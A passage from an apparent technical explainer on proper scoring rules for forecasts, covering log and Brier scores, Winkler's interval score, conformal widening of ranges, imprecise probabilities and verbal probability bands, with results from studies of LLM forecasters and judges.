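Wheatcroft also tested how quickly each score identifies the better of two forecasters. In one simulation, based on bookmakers' odds for 39,343 matches, one forecaster always gave the true probabilities and the other gave those of a different match with similar odds. The log score identified the better forecaster more often than the Brier score or RPS did when the two forecasts were very similar, but the choice of score mattered little when they differed more.

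We would expect this from statistical theory, because comparing total log scores amounts to a likelihood-ratio test, the most powerful way to decide between two fully specified distributions. But the advantage depends on one forecaster being exactly right. Wheatcroft acknowledges that real forecasters never are, and that different proper scores will then often rank their errors differently.

Differences in the log score are also easy to interpret. If one model's average log score (with natural logarithms) is 0.1 lower than another's, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct categories is about 10% higher. When many people rate each item, a judge's expected log score exceeds the best possible score by the KL divergence between the raters' distribution and the judge's.

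The main practical drawback of the log score is how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. A model that gives a probability of zero to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset. Even a probability of 0.1% gives a penalty of 6.9, about the same as the total for 690 correct answers given with 99% confidence. A model can get such a penalty for a correct answer if the reference label was a typing error. The Brier score cannot exceed 2 and RPS cannot exceed 1, so they are safer when some labels are wrong.

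### Training on different scores

Honest reporting is optimal under every strictly proper score, but a model trained for a limited number of updates may never reach that optimum. The scores also differ in how strongly they push the model toward it during training. When an event happens, having forecast it at 1% instead of 5% raises the log penalty from 3.0 to 4.6, but the Brier penalty only from 0.90 to 0.98.

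Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events. For each question, the model saw only articles published before a cutoff date and produced eight forecasts. The researchers used a scoring rule to reward each forecast based on what later happened, and training made forecasts with rewards above the group's average more likely. They did not divide the rewards by their spread within the group, as many training methods do, because this could distort the incentive to report honest probabilities.

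They repeated the training with five strictly proper rules. Besides the log and Brier scores, these were the spherical score and two rules from the beta family, which lets a developer choose the probability thresholds that matter most. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities and Beta(8,8) those near 50%. The results on 965 new questions were as follows, where calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies:

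| Rule used in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

For comparison, a forecaster who always said 28.5%, the share of questions in which the event happened, would have had a Brier score of 0.204. All five rules improved the model, and the first four gave it similar Brier scores. Beta(8,8) did worst, perhaps because it puts little weight on the low probabilities that suited many of these questions.

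Training with the log score and training with the Brier score gave results too close to rank reliably. Turtel and colleagues trained three models with each score, using different random seeds. The average Brier score was 0.165 for the log-trained models and 0.166 for the Brier-trained ones, but individual models ranged from 0.164 to 0.168. The log-trained models also had a lower average calibration error (0.043 against 0.066), although one of the three did no better than the Brier-trained models.

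The researchers found a clearer difference when they used a statistical model to separate the sources of error. The Brier-trained models made more use of relevant information, while the log-trained models' forecasts had less bias and random variation. Someone who plans to average many forecasts might prefer Brier training, since averaging reduces random variation. The experiment doesn't show whether RPS would train better graders, because it used only yes/no questions, for which RPS and the Brier score are the same.

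### The distribution behind a judge's grade

Evaluators can usually get a distribution from an LLM judge without training it to give one. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the evaluator asks for only a grade, reads the probabilities of the tokens for the valid grades, and rescales them to add up to 1.

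If the judge reasons before grading, the probabilities at the end reflect only the uncertainty that remains after that line of reasoning. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore have the judge reason and answer many times, and count how often each grade comes up. This takes more computation, and a grade that never comes up gets a probability of zero, so using the log score requires setting a minimum probability for each grade.

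The gain from using the full distribution can be large. Suppose a judge on a five-point scale gives grade 3 a probability of 45% and grade 4 a probability of 55%, and those probabilities are right. The expected RPS is 0.062 for the full distribution and 0.113 if the evaluator records only the 4 and treats it as certain.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean of a judge's distribution with its most likely answer, using GPT-4o and three smaller models. In most of their tests, the judge had to identify which of two chatbot responses people preferred. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. Much of the difference came from ties. When GPT-4o graded responses one at a time from 1 to 9, both responses had the same most likely grade in 17% of the pairs in one benchmark. In 72% of those tied pairs, the response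 with the higher mean was the better one.

Asking the judge to reason before grading narrowed the distributions. On the same benchmark, GPT-4o's grades, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, had an average standard deviation of 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, leaving out the reasoning raised the accuracy of the mean from 72.7% to 79.3%. Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt in each setting, with models that are now old, so current judges may behave differently.

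They also compared the judges' distributions with those of human raters, using 1,000 chatbot responses that several people had rated from 0 to 4 on five qualities. They measured the average absolute gap between cumulative probabilities, which is 0 when the distributions are identical. For helpfulness, the gap was 0.188 with GPT-4o's full distribution and 0.218 with its most likely grade. GPT-4o's full distribution was also closer on the other four qualities, and Llama's was closer on all five. With only a few raters per response, absolute gaps tend to favor a single confident grade, so the true advantage of the full distribution may be larger. The full distribution brought little improvement for preferences between two responses.

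A judge's uncertainty only roughly predicts where people will disagree. The rank correlation between the spread of GPT-4o's grades and the spread of the human ratings was 0.24 for helpfulness and 0.36 for correctness, but about zero for complexity and verbosity. Some of the spread in GPT-4o's grades also reflects how people write numbers. When it graded from 1 to 99 after reasoning, it gave each multiple of five an average probability of 3.6%, but gave each number next to a multiple of five only 0.2%.

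## Scoring numerical ranges

The simplest check on numerical ranges with a stated confidence level is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value, but it is easy to game. A forecaster asked for 90% ranges can give an unbounded range nine times out of ten and an extremely narrow one the tenth time. Coverage will be 90%, but none of the ranges will be useful. A model can also reach 90% coverage with poor ranges unintentionally, if they are far too wide for easy questions and far too narrow for hard ones.

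### Winkler's interval score

In 1972 the statistician Robert Winkler proposed a score that takes account of width as well as misses. For a range from $l$ to $u$ with level $1-\alpha$ and a true value $y$, it is:

$$\text{interval score} = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each unit by which the range misses the true value adds 20 to the score. If the true value is 25, a range of 10 to 30 scores 20, because only its width counts. If the true value is 35, the range misses by 5 and scores 20 + 20 × 5 = 120. The penalty per unit rises with the stated level, to 40 for a 95% range and 200 for a 99% range.

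The trick with unbounded ranges now fails because a single unbounded range has an infinite score. A milder version also fails. Suppose a quantity is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An honest forecaster always gives a 90% range of −1.64 to 1.64, while one gaming the metric gives −4 to 4 nine times out of ten and the single point 0 the rest of the time. Both have 90% coverage, but the honest forecaster's average score is 4.1 and the other's is 8.8.

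A model with lower coverage can also get a better score. *Fabric retrofit scenario analysis under uncertainty for an urban housing stock* (2026) compares six kinds of machine-learning model that predict homes' energy and environmental ratings. For the environmental rating, the 90% ranges from a random forest had higher coverage than those from CatBoost, another model built from decision trees. But they were wider (20.8 points on average, compared with 17.5) and had a worse average score (30.2, compared with 26.5). Subtracting the average width from the average score leaves a penalty for misses of about 9 points for each model. Since the random forest missed less often, its misses were larger on average.

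### Which range the score rewards

Suppose a forecaster raises the upper limit of a 90% range by one small unit. The extra width always adds 1 to the penalty, but the change subtracts 20 if the true value lies above the limit. On average, these effects cancel when the probability of the true value lying above the limit is 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so the best range leaves a 5% probability on each side. Statisticians call this the equal-tailed range.

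People who ask for a 90% range may have something else in mind, such as the shortest range that contains the true value with 90% probability. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, examined which kinds of range are elicitable, meaning that some score makes reporting them truthfully the uniquely best strategy:

| Request | Elicitable? | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|
| A 90% range with 5% on each side | Yes | Interval score |
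| The shortest 90% range | Not in practically relevant settings | None |
| Any range with 90% probability | No | None |
| The most probable range of a fixed width | Yes | Hit or miss |

Many scores work for equal-tailed ranges, but the interval score is essentially the only one that also treats misses above and below the range alike and is unaffected by adding a constant to every number.

Equal-tailed and shortest ranges coincide for a symmetric distribution with a single peak, but they can differ considerably for a skewed one. Suppose a forecaster believes that a repair delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days, so that longer delays are progressively less likely. The shortest 90% range is 0 to 23 days. The equal-tailed range is 0.5 to 30 days, which leaves out the most likely delays. The equal-tailed range still has the better expected interval score, at 39.7 compared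 with 43.0 for the shortest range (lower is better).

No score can fix this in general, as an example by Frongillo and Kash, discussed by Brehmer and Gneiting, shows. Two distributions each put 10% of their probability evenly between 2 and 5. The first spreads the other 90% evenly between 0 and 1, and the second spreads it evenly between 0 and 2, so their shortest 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 0 to 2. Any blend of the two has less than 90% of its probability between 0 and 1, even if the second contributes only 1%, so its shortest 90% range is 0 to 2.

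A suitable score would have to favor "0 to 1" under the first distribution and "0 to 2" under the second and under every blend of the two. The expected score under a blend is the weighted average of the expected scores under the two distributions. As the blend shifts from the first to the second, the advantage of "0 to 1" therefore shrinks steadily and reaches zero at some blend in between. The two answers tie at that blend, although only "0 to 2" is correct, so no suitable score exists.

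Brehmer and Gneiting extend the result to much broader classes of distributions. They leave open whether a score exists when every value has some probability density, as in a mixture of bell curves.

### Requests without a level, and preset buckets

Asking for "a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer" is ambiguous, because the ranges from the 1st to the 91st percentile and from the 5th to the 95th both qualify. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* considers only equal-tailed ranges, since others are conceptually hard to evaluate. The simplest solution is to ask the model for its 5th and 95th percentiles.

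A request that states no level is worse, because the evaluator doesn't know how heavily to penalize each unit of a miss. If a forecaster interprets "a likely range" as 50% and the evaluator scores it as 90%, the forecaster's average score for a normally distributed quantity will be 77% higher than that of someone with identical beliefs who guessed the intended level.

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, removed the instruction to give 90% ranges from their forecasting prompt for two models. Coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and both models' scores got more than 50% worse. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models produce less calibrated ranges without a stated level. But a range without a stated level has no target coverage, so the result may only mean that the models chose a lower level than the evaluators had in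 mind.

Some evaluators instead ask the model to pick from preset buckets, such as 0 to 10, 10 to 20 and 20 to 30 million. If only the correct bucket earns credit, the model should pick the most probable one. Penalizing distance, as weighted kappa does, can change the best choice. Suppose a model gives the three buckets probabilities of 40%, 25% and 35%. It should pick the first if only the correct bucket earns credit. With linear penalties it should pick the second, even though that is the least probable, because its expected distance from the truth is 0.75 buckets, compared with 0.95 for the first. Evaluators should therefore state the scoring rule in the prompt.

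Buckets of unequal width cause another problem, since a bucket can be the most probable merely because it is wide. An evaluator can ask for a probability for each bucket instead of a single choice, and score the answer with RPS.

### Scoring on a log scale

The interval score has the same units as the quantity. If one question concerns a country's population and another concerns the number of goals in a match, only the first will affect the average. Many evaluators therefore take logarithms of both limits and of the true value before calculating the score. The width becomes $\ln(u/l)$, and a miss counts by its ratio to the nearest limit. Here are both versions for some 90% ranges:

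| Range | True value | Ordinary score | Log-scale score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 | 25 | 20 | 1.1 |
| 10 to 30 | 35 | 120 | 4.2 |
| 10 to 30 | 5 | 120 | 15.0 |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 4.2 |

For a range of 10 to 30, values of 5 and 35 receive the same penalty on a linear scale because each misses the range by 5. On a log scale, 5 receives a much larger penalty because it is half the lower limit, while 35 is only a sixth above the upper limit. Greenberg (2018) points out in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* that changing the units does not change the log-scale score.

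The log-scale score is still proper. Logarithms preserve order, so the 5th percentile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 5th percentile, and a forecaster's best answer stays the same. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) warn against taking the logarithm of an ordinary score instead, because this makes large penalties count for too little. In their simulated example, it made overconfident models score best.

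Bosse and colleagues also compared the two scales on real forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, made by seven models for 32 European locations between March 2021 and December 2022. They used the weighted interval score, which combines interval scores at several levels with the error of the median. The models' ranking on a single forecast was mostly the same on both scales, but their relative scores differed considerably after averaging over many forecasts. An ensemble that combined the forecasts came first on both scales. The ordinary scale penalized models heavily for missing a peak, when numbers were high, while the log scale penalized them more for missing the start of a new wave.

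The right emphasis depends on how the forecast will be used. A hospital planning beds may care most about the absolute number of patients, while someone who wants early warning may care more about growth. For general questions, Greenberg suggests the ordinary scale when the answers are of similar size (such as the year of a 20th-century event) and the log scale when they span many orders of magnitude (such as the number of trees in the United States).

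The log scale can't handle zero or negative values, so it doesn't suit profits, temperatures in Celsius or changes in a rate. It also fails for some quantities that are never negative, such as deaths, because a reasonable range of 0 to 5 is infinitely wide on a log scale. A common remedy for counts is to add a constant $a$ to every number. The choice of $a$ affects the results, because a small one gives more weight to small quantities. In the COVID-19 data, $a$ = 0.001 gave the smallest locations the most weight, and a very large $a$ reproduced the pattern of the ordinary scale. As a rule of thumb, Bosse and colleagues say that the constant makes little difference to values more than five times as large as $a$.

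### How often LLMs' ranges contain the truth

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, introduced FermiEval, a test that uses estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten, and the models give a range of whole exponents. Ranges with a stated level of 99% contained the true answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher level hardly helped, as these results for GPT-4o mini on 500 questions show. (Log probabilities are explained after the table.)

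| Stated level | Coverage, model's own range | Coverage, log probabilities | Score, model's own range | Score, log probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

The score of the model's own ranges rises almost in proportion to the penalty for a miss, which is 20, 40 and 200 at the three levels. We would expect this if the model gave nearly the same ranges whatever level the prompt stated.

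Epstein and colleagues propose a different explanation, which they call the perception tunnel. On each attempt, the model's answer is based on a random slice of its full distribution, as if that slice were the whole. A slice containing 65% of the probability would give coverage of about 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, close to the observed figures. But a model that ignored the stated level would also have flat coverage, so these data can't show which explanation is right.

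The log-probability columns come from a second method, in which the researchers read the probability of each exponent directly from the model. They added exponents to a set, most probable first, until the total probability passed the stated level. They then scored the range from the lowest to the highest exponent in the set. This raised coverage at every level but worsened the score at 90%.

Part of the reason may be that the method collects the most probable values first, which tends to produce a short range, while the interval score rewards equal tails. Suppose the model gives the exponents 3, 4, 5 and 6 probabilities of 50%, 30%, 12% and 8%. The method stops at 5, since the first three add up to 92%. Under the model's own probabilities, the range 3 to 5 has an expected score of 2 + 20 × 0.08 = 3.6. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the same probabilities are 3 and 6, and that range has a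 lower, and therefore better, expected score of 3. Using those percentiles would have been a fairer test of the model.

Whole-number answers also complicate coverage. Brehmer and Gneiting describe a count that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. Four ranges qualify as equal-tailed 80% ranges, and all have an expected score of 3, but their coverage varies from 80% to 100%. A perfect forecaster on FermiEval could therefore have coverage well above the stated level, so 65% may be even further below ideal coverage than it appears.

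The models in FermiEval were small and are now old. *QuantSightBench* tested 11 larger models on 1,000 questions drawn from news articles, whose answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search a fixed collection of earlier articles before giving a 90% range. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 the lowest, at 61.5%. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when it was above 100,000.

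Coverage and score ranked some models differently. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 (74.6% compared with 75.3%) but a clearly better log-scale interval score. The difference in coverage is seven questions out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. The better score means GPT-5.1's ranges were narrower, its misses were smaller, or both.

More reasoning doesn't reliably improve coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko found that Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low reasoning effort to 73% at high effort, but GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that every model's 95% ranges contained the true value far less than 95% of the time, and GPT-5.2's did so only 20% of the time. Averaged over models, higher effort produced wider ranges without a significant gain in coverage.

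*CausalDS* (2026) provides evidence on more recent models. It had AI agents running on twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, analyze data from invented scenarios whose true causal effects are known. Of the 1,623 numerical answers that counted as materially wrong, 60% had an estimate within 25% of the true effect but a 95% range that missed it. This share was between 54% and 66% for every model. Because these percentages cover only wrong answers, they don't show how often the ranges contained the true effect overall, and even perfectly calibrated 95% ranges miss 5% of the time. Still, the results suggest that newer models often estimate an effect well but misjudge how far off they might be.

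### When one miss dominates the average

The penalty for a miss can be so large that a few questions may determine which model has the better average. On one *CausalDS* task, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.22 on the first run, 10 on the second and 0.23 on the third. *CausalDS* caps the score at 10, so the second score might have been higher without the cap.

Reporting the median score instead of the mean would solve this problem but create a worse one. A model could narrow its 95% ranges until they contained the truth only slightly more than half the time, and the median would improve because it doesn't depend on how bad the misses are. *CausalDS* rejects the median for this reason and instead averages the scores after capping each at 10, which it acknowledges is a compromise. The capped score is no longer proper, because a model so uncertain that its honest range would reach the cap through width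 alone loses nothing by giving a single number, and scores better if that number is right.

*CausalDS* also divides each score by 1 plus the size of the true effect, so that large effects don't dominate. This also makes the score improper, although the benchmark's documentation doesn't describe it that way. Bosse and colleagues warn that scaling by the true value can make a score improper. For example, a model that considers effects of 1 and 9 equally likely can improve its expected score by shifting its range downward, because the same miss is penalized five times as heavily if the effect is 1. Dividing by something known in advance, such as last year's value, avoids the problem.

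An evaluator who wants to keep the score proper can report the uncapped mean alongside the largest individual scores and check whether the ranking stays the same without them.

### Widening ranges after the fact

If a model's ranges are consistently too narrow, an evaluator can widen them using questions with known answers. The usual method is conformal prediction. In the version that Epstein and colleagues used, it works as follows:

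1. Collect the model's ranges for $n$ questions with known answers.
2. For each question, calculate how far the true value lies outside the range. If it lies inside, record the distance to the nearest limit as a negative number.
3. Sort these numbers from smallest to largest and take the one in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up.
4. Move both limits of every new range outward by that amount.

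With 99 questions and a 90% level, the method uses the 90th number. If that number is 4, a new range of 10 to 30 becomes 6 to 34. If it is negative, the ranges were too wide and the method narrows them.

The new ranges then contain the truth with a probability of at least 90%, no matter how poor the model's original ranges were. On FermiEval, the method brought coverage close to the stated level for all three main models and cut their average score at the 99% level by 59%. Very high levels require many questions because the adjustment depends on the worst misses. At the 99% level with 500 questions, the adjustment equals the fifth-largest number on the list. With fewer than 99 questions, the method can guarantee 99% coverage only by making the ranges infinitely wide.

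The guarantee requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order. A model adjusted on last year's questions may miss the intended coverage when the world changes. In *Know When the Equation Is Wrong*, Cham, Tama and Wang (2026) tested conformal ranges around equations that an LLM had helped find. The ranges reached the intended coverage on data similar to the training data but often fell short on inputs outside the span of that data. Coverage improved when the researchers widened the ranges more where plausible equations disagreed.

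Even with exchangeable questions, the guarantee applies only to average coverage. Coverage could be 98% on easy questions and 82% on hard ones, and a user who asks mostly hard questions would get close to the lower figure. Adding the same amount to every range doesn't distinguish easy questions from hard ones, or ensure that misses are split equally above and below the ranges. If a model nearly always guesses too low, nearly all the remaining misses will be above the range, and shifting the ranges upward would be better than widening them on both sides.

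The guarantee also does not make the ranges informative. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) applied several conformal methods to the ratings of LLM judges. The methods that most consistently reached 90% coverage produced the widest ranges. On a set of reasoning tasks, these were often more than 3.8 points wide, which is nearly the whole of a scale from 1 to 5. Methods with narrower ranges frequently had coverage below 85%.

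After conformal widening, any model can reach roughly 90% coverage, even one that gives the same range for every question, so coverage no longer separates good models from bad ones. The interval score still does, because a model whose original ranges are wider on hard questions needs less widening on easy ones. Evaluators should also report coverage and the interval score for the original ranges, to show how well the model estimates its own uncertainty.

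## Scoring ranges of probability

Coverage can't score a forecast such as "60 to 80% likely", because the event either happens (100%) or doesn't (0%), and neither value lies inside the range. Every such forecast would count as a miss, however good, and a model could raise its coverage only by extending its ranges to 0% or 100%.

Forecasters give such ranges for different reasons. Some have a definite number in mind, say 70%, and choose the band that contains it because the question offers only bands. Others are unsure of the number itself. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who relies on several weather stations that may conflict. Replacing a definite number with a band loses information, but a range that reflects doubt about the number contains more information than a single number would. Finding a score that rewards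 this extra information is difficult.

### Reducing the range to one point

An evaluator can pick one point in the range and calculate its Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. In each cell below, the first figure is the penalty if the event happens and the second is the penalty if it doesn't:

| Report | Midpoint | Worst point | Best point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 or 0.49 | 0.09 or 0.49 | 0.09 or 0.49 |
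| 60 to 80% | 0.09 or 0.49 | 0.16 or 0.64 | 0.04 or 0.36 |
| 50 to 90% | 0.09 or 0.49 | 0.25 or 0.81 | 0.01 or 0.25 |
| 0 to 100% | 0.25 or 0.25 | 1 or 1 | 0 or 0 |

Midpoint scoring ignores a range's width, so a model can report any width without affecting its score. Worst-point scoring penalizes width, so someone who believes "60 to 80%" gets a better score by reporting 70%, whether or not the event happens. Best-point scoring rewards width, so "0 to 100%" gets a perfect score every time.

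Combining the scores at the worst and best points of a range doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the penalty is 40% of the worst-point score plus 60% of the best-point score. Because of these weights, a forecaster who is sure that the probability is exactly 70% minimizes the expected penalty by reporting a range of 61 to 78%.

### Counting the events in a bucket

Another approach is to collect all the events that a model placed in the 60 to 80% bucket and check whether 60 to 80% of them happened. This requires many events. Suppose the bucket holds 20 independent events, each with a true chance of 70%. The share that happens will still fall outside the bucket about 22% of the time. If the true chance is 85%, which is outside the bucket, the share will fall inside it about 35% of the time. With 200 events, these error rates drop to less than 1% and about 3%.

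Even with enough events, the check tests only the average. If 15 events have a 90% chance and 5 have a 10% chance, about 14 of the 20 will happen, which is 70%. A model that puts all of them in the 60 to 80% bucket will probably pass, although none of them belongs there.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines a version of calibration that pools events with different ranges. The number of events that happen should lie between the sum of the lower limits and the sum of the upper limits. For ten events at 60 to 80% and ten at 10 to 30%, between 7 and 11 should happen. An insurer that pays the same amount for each event could use those limits to set a budget. But a model that always answers "0 to 100%" also passes this test, so an evaluator has to report how wide the ranges are as well.

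When the events are similar, it may be better to ask the model for a 90% range for the number that will happen. A count can fall inside a range, so the interval score applies. This doesn't help with a one-off event, such as a particular bill passing.

### Why no score singles out the honest range

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, generalized the Brier score to forecasts with separate lower and upper probabilities. In 2012 they proved that no continuous, real-valued score is strictly proper for such forecasts, which means that no such score makes the honest range the uniquely best report. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, prove a slightly more general version, with these assumptions:

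- The score is a single number, possibly infinite.
- It depends only on the reported range and on whether the event happens.
- Very similar ranges get very similar scores.
- A forecaster who considers one report acceptable also accepts any report that scores at least as well whatever happens.
- The only report that forecasters consider acceptable is their own range.

The assumptions conflict because a range has two limits that can move separately. If a range changes gradually from "60 to 80%" to "50 to 80%", then to "50 to 90%", then to "60 to 90%", and finally back to "60 to 80%", the penalty if the event happens also changes gradually and ends where it started. Two different ranges along the way must therefore have the same penalty. Whichever of the two has the lower penalty if the event doesn't happen is at least as good as the other in every case, so a forecaster who believes the other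 range has no reason to prefer reporting it. If those penalties are equal too, the score doesn't distinguish the two ranges at all. Single probabilities don't have this problem because they lie on a line, so the penalty if the event happens can fall steadily as the probability rises from 0% to 100%, without repeating a value.

Dropping the third assumption, continuity, hardly helps. The same argument applies to a loop of ranges that differ by tiny amounts, so the score would have to jump somewhere among any group of neighboring ranges. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler see no principled reason to accept such a score.

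Singh and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion from a stricter definition, under which an honest report must be at least as good as any other for every probability in the forecaster's range. They prove that a scoring rule can meet this condition only if it gives every report the same score. For example, a forecaster who knows nothing has an honest range of 0 to 100%, and reporting that range must score at least as well as reporting "70%" whatever happens. But a forecaster who believes exactly 70% must also expect "70%" to score at least as well as "0 to 100%". Both conditions hold only if the two reports always get the same score.

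### Replies to the impossibility result

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would give up the last assumption on their list. They argue that forecasters should find their own range acceptable, but that it need not be the only acceptable one. They add a few plausible conditions, for example that a range lying entirely closer to the truth than another must score better. Every scoring rule that remains amounts to scoring a single point somewhere inside the range. One such rule scores the midpoint, so it treats "50%" and "0 to 100%" as equally accurate.

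Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler don't consider this a serious problem, because they think the width describes the quality of the evidence and not accuracy. Someone who has flipped a coin many times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but only the first has much evidence for it. This position is reasonable for philosophers, but an evaluator can't tell from the scores whether a model's widths are honest. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler themselves call the midpoint score useless to an experimenter who wants to elicit beliefs.

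The philosopher Jim Joyce denies that a single number can measure the accuracy of a range of probabilities. The score for "60 to 80%" could then also be a range, from 0.04 to 0.16 if the event happens. But two such ranges can overlap, and then they don't show which forecast was better.

Singh and colleagues have the person who will use the forecast tell the forecaster in advance how they might reduce the range to a single probability. The user then chooses the exact method at random after seeing the report. In a simple version, the user draws a random point between the two limits and scores that point. A forecaster who applies the same random draw to their own beliefs does best by reporting their true range.

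That condition is strong. If a point is equally likely to come from anywhere in the range, its average Brier score equals the midpoint's score plus one twelfth of the squared width. For "60 to 80%" the penalty is 0.003. Training a model to minimize its average score on real events would therefore teach it to give single probabilities. The method may work for people who agree to judge their reports by the user's rule, but it gives wider ranges no advantage in an ordinary benchmark.

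Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, avoid scoring the range itself. They use an ordinary strictly proper score for single probabilities and work out which forecasts a person with imprecise beliefs would consider acceptable. The answer depends on how the person makes decisions. Take an example from Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, a coin from a factory whose coins land heads either 25% or 75% of the time:

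| The forecaster accepts | Acceptable forecasts of heads |
|---|---|
| Any forecast that is best under at least one of the probabilities | 25% and 75% |
| Any forecast that no rival beats under both probabilities | Everything from 25 to 75% |
| Only the forecast with the best worst case (Brier score) | 50% |

An evaluator can't infer a forecaster's beliefs from the answers without knowing which rule the forecaster follows. The method also recovers those beliefs without showing whether the range was good.

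None of these proposals is ready for routine use in evaluating models. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) describes the closest recent work on scoring sets of probabilities as mainly theoretical, without a fully operational protocol. For now, evaluators comparing models on yes/no events should ask each model for a single probability.

### Verbal bands

People often express ranges of probability in words. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that Kennedy took this to mean the odds were favorable.

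Researchers who use such words with language models often define them by numerical bands, but the bands differ. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers models ten phrases and defines "almost certain" as 90 to 100%. Guidelines for US intelligence analysts have defined the same phrase as 86 to 100% in one version and 95 to 99% in another. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its bands from a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions, which is a better basis if the answers are for the public.

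A model may also use probability words inconsistently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests this by giving a model a number, asking for a phrase that describes it, and checking whether the phrase leads back to a similar number. An evaluator scoring verbal answers should therefore state in the prompt which probability band each phrase covers.

### What coarse buckets cost

If a band is shorthand for a number, an evaluator can measure what the rounding costs. Suppose a model gives many events a probability of 95%, and 95% of them happen. The model has to choose from five equal buckets, so the evaluator scores each forecast as 90%, the midpoint of "80 to 100%". The expected Brier scores are:

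$$\text{reporting } 0.95:\quad 0.95\times 0.05^2 + 0.05\times 0.95^2 = 0.0475$$

$$\text{rounded to } 0.90:\quad 0.95\times 0.10^2 + 0.05\times 0.90^2 = 0.0500$$

The increase of 0.0025 is the square of the rounding distance, as it always is for calibrated forecasts, and it makes the score about 5% worse. Rounding a calibrated 99% to 90% makes the score 82% worse because the original penalty is so small.

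Rounding can also help. If a model forecasts 95% for a set of events and only 85% of them happen, it was overconfident, and rounding its forecasts to 90% improves the expected score from 0.1375 to 0.1300.

Friedman and colleagues measured the effect on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made about 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. They rounded every forecast to the midpoint of its bucket and calculated how much worse the Brier score became on each question. Seven buckets correspond to official lists of phrases, three to low, medium and high confidence, and two to expressions such as "we assess", which convey only that something is more likely than not. These are the average increases, with medians in brackets:

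| | 7 buckets | 3 buckets | 2 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained groups | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their averages are so high partly because a percentage increase can be enormous when the original score is close to zero, so the medians better represent a typical question. Even by the median, three buckets made their scores 55% worse.

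Overconfidence can hide the accuracy lost to rounding, as happened with the most extreme forecasts, those below 15% or above 85%. Rounding these to seven buckets made the average score 3.4% worse but the median 0.5% better for forecasters as a whole. For superforecasters, it made the average 86% worse and the median 32% worse. If rounding doesn't worsen a model's score, the model may be too poorly calibrated for the detail to matter, and the same buckets could worsen a better model's score.

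The volunteers gave numbers, and Friedman and colleagues rounded them afterwards, so the study doesn't show how people would have forecast if they could use only words. The researchers also assumed that readers take each phrase to mean the midpoint of its band. Kennedy's reading of "a fair chance" suggests that the loss in practice can be larger.

### Training a model to choose a confidence level

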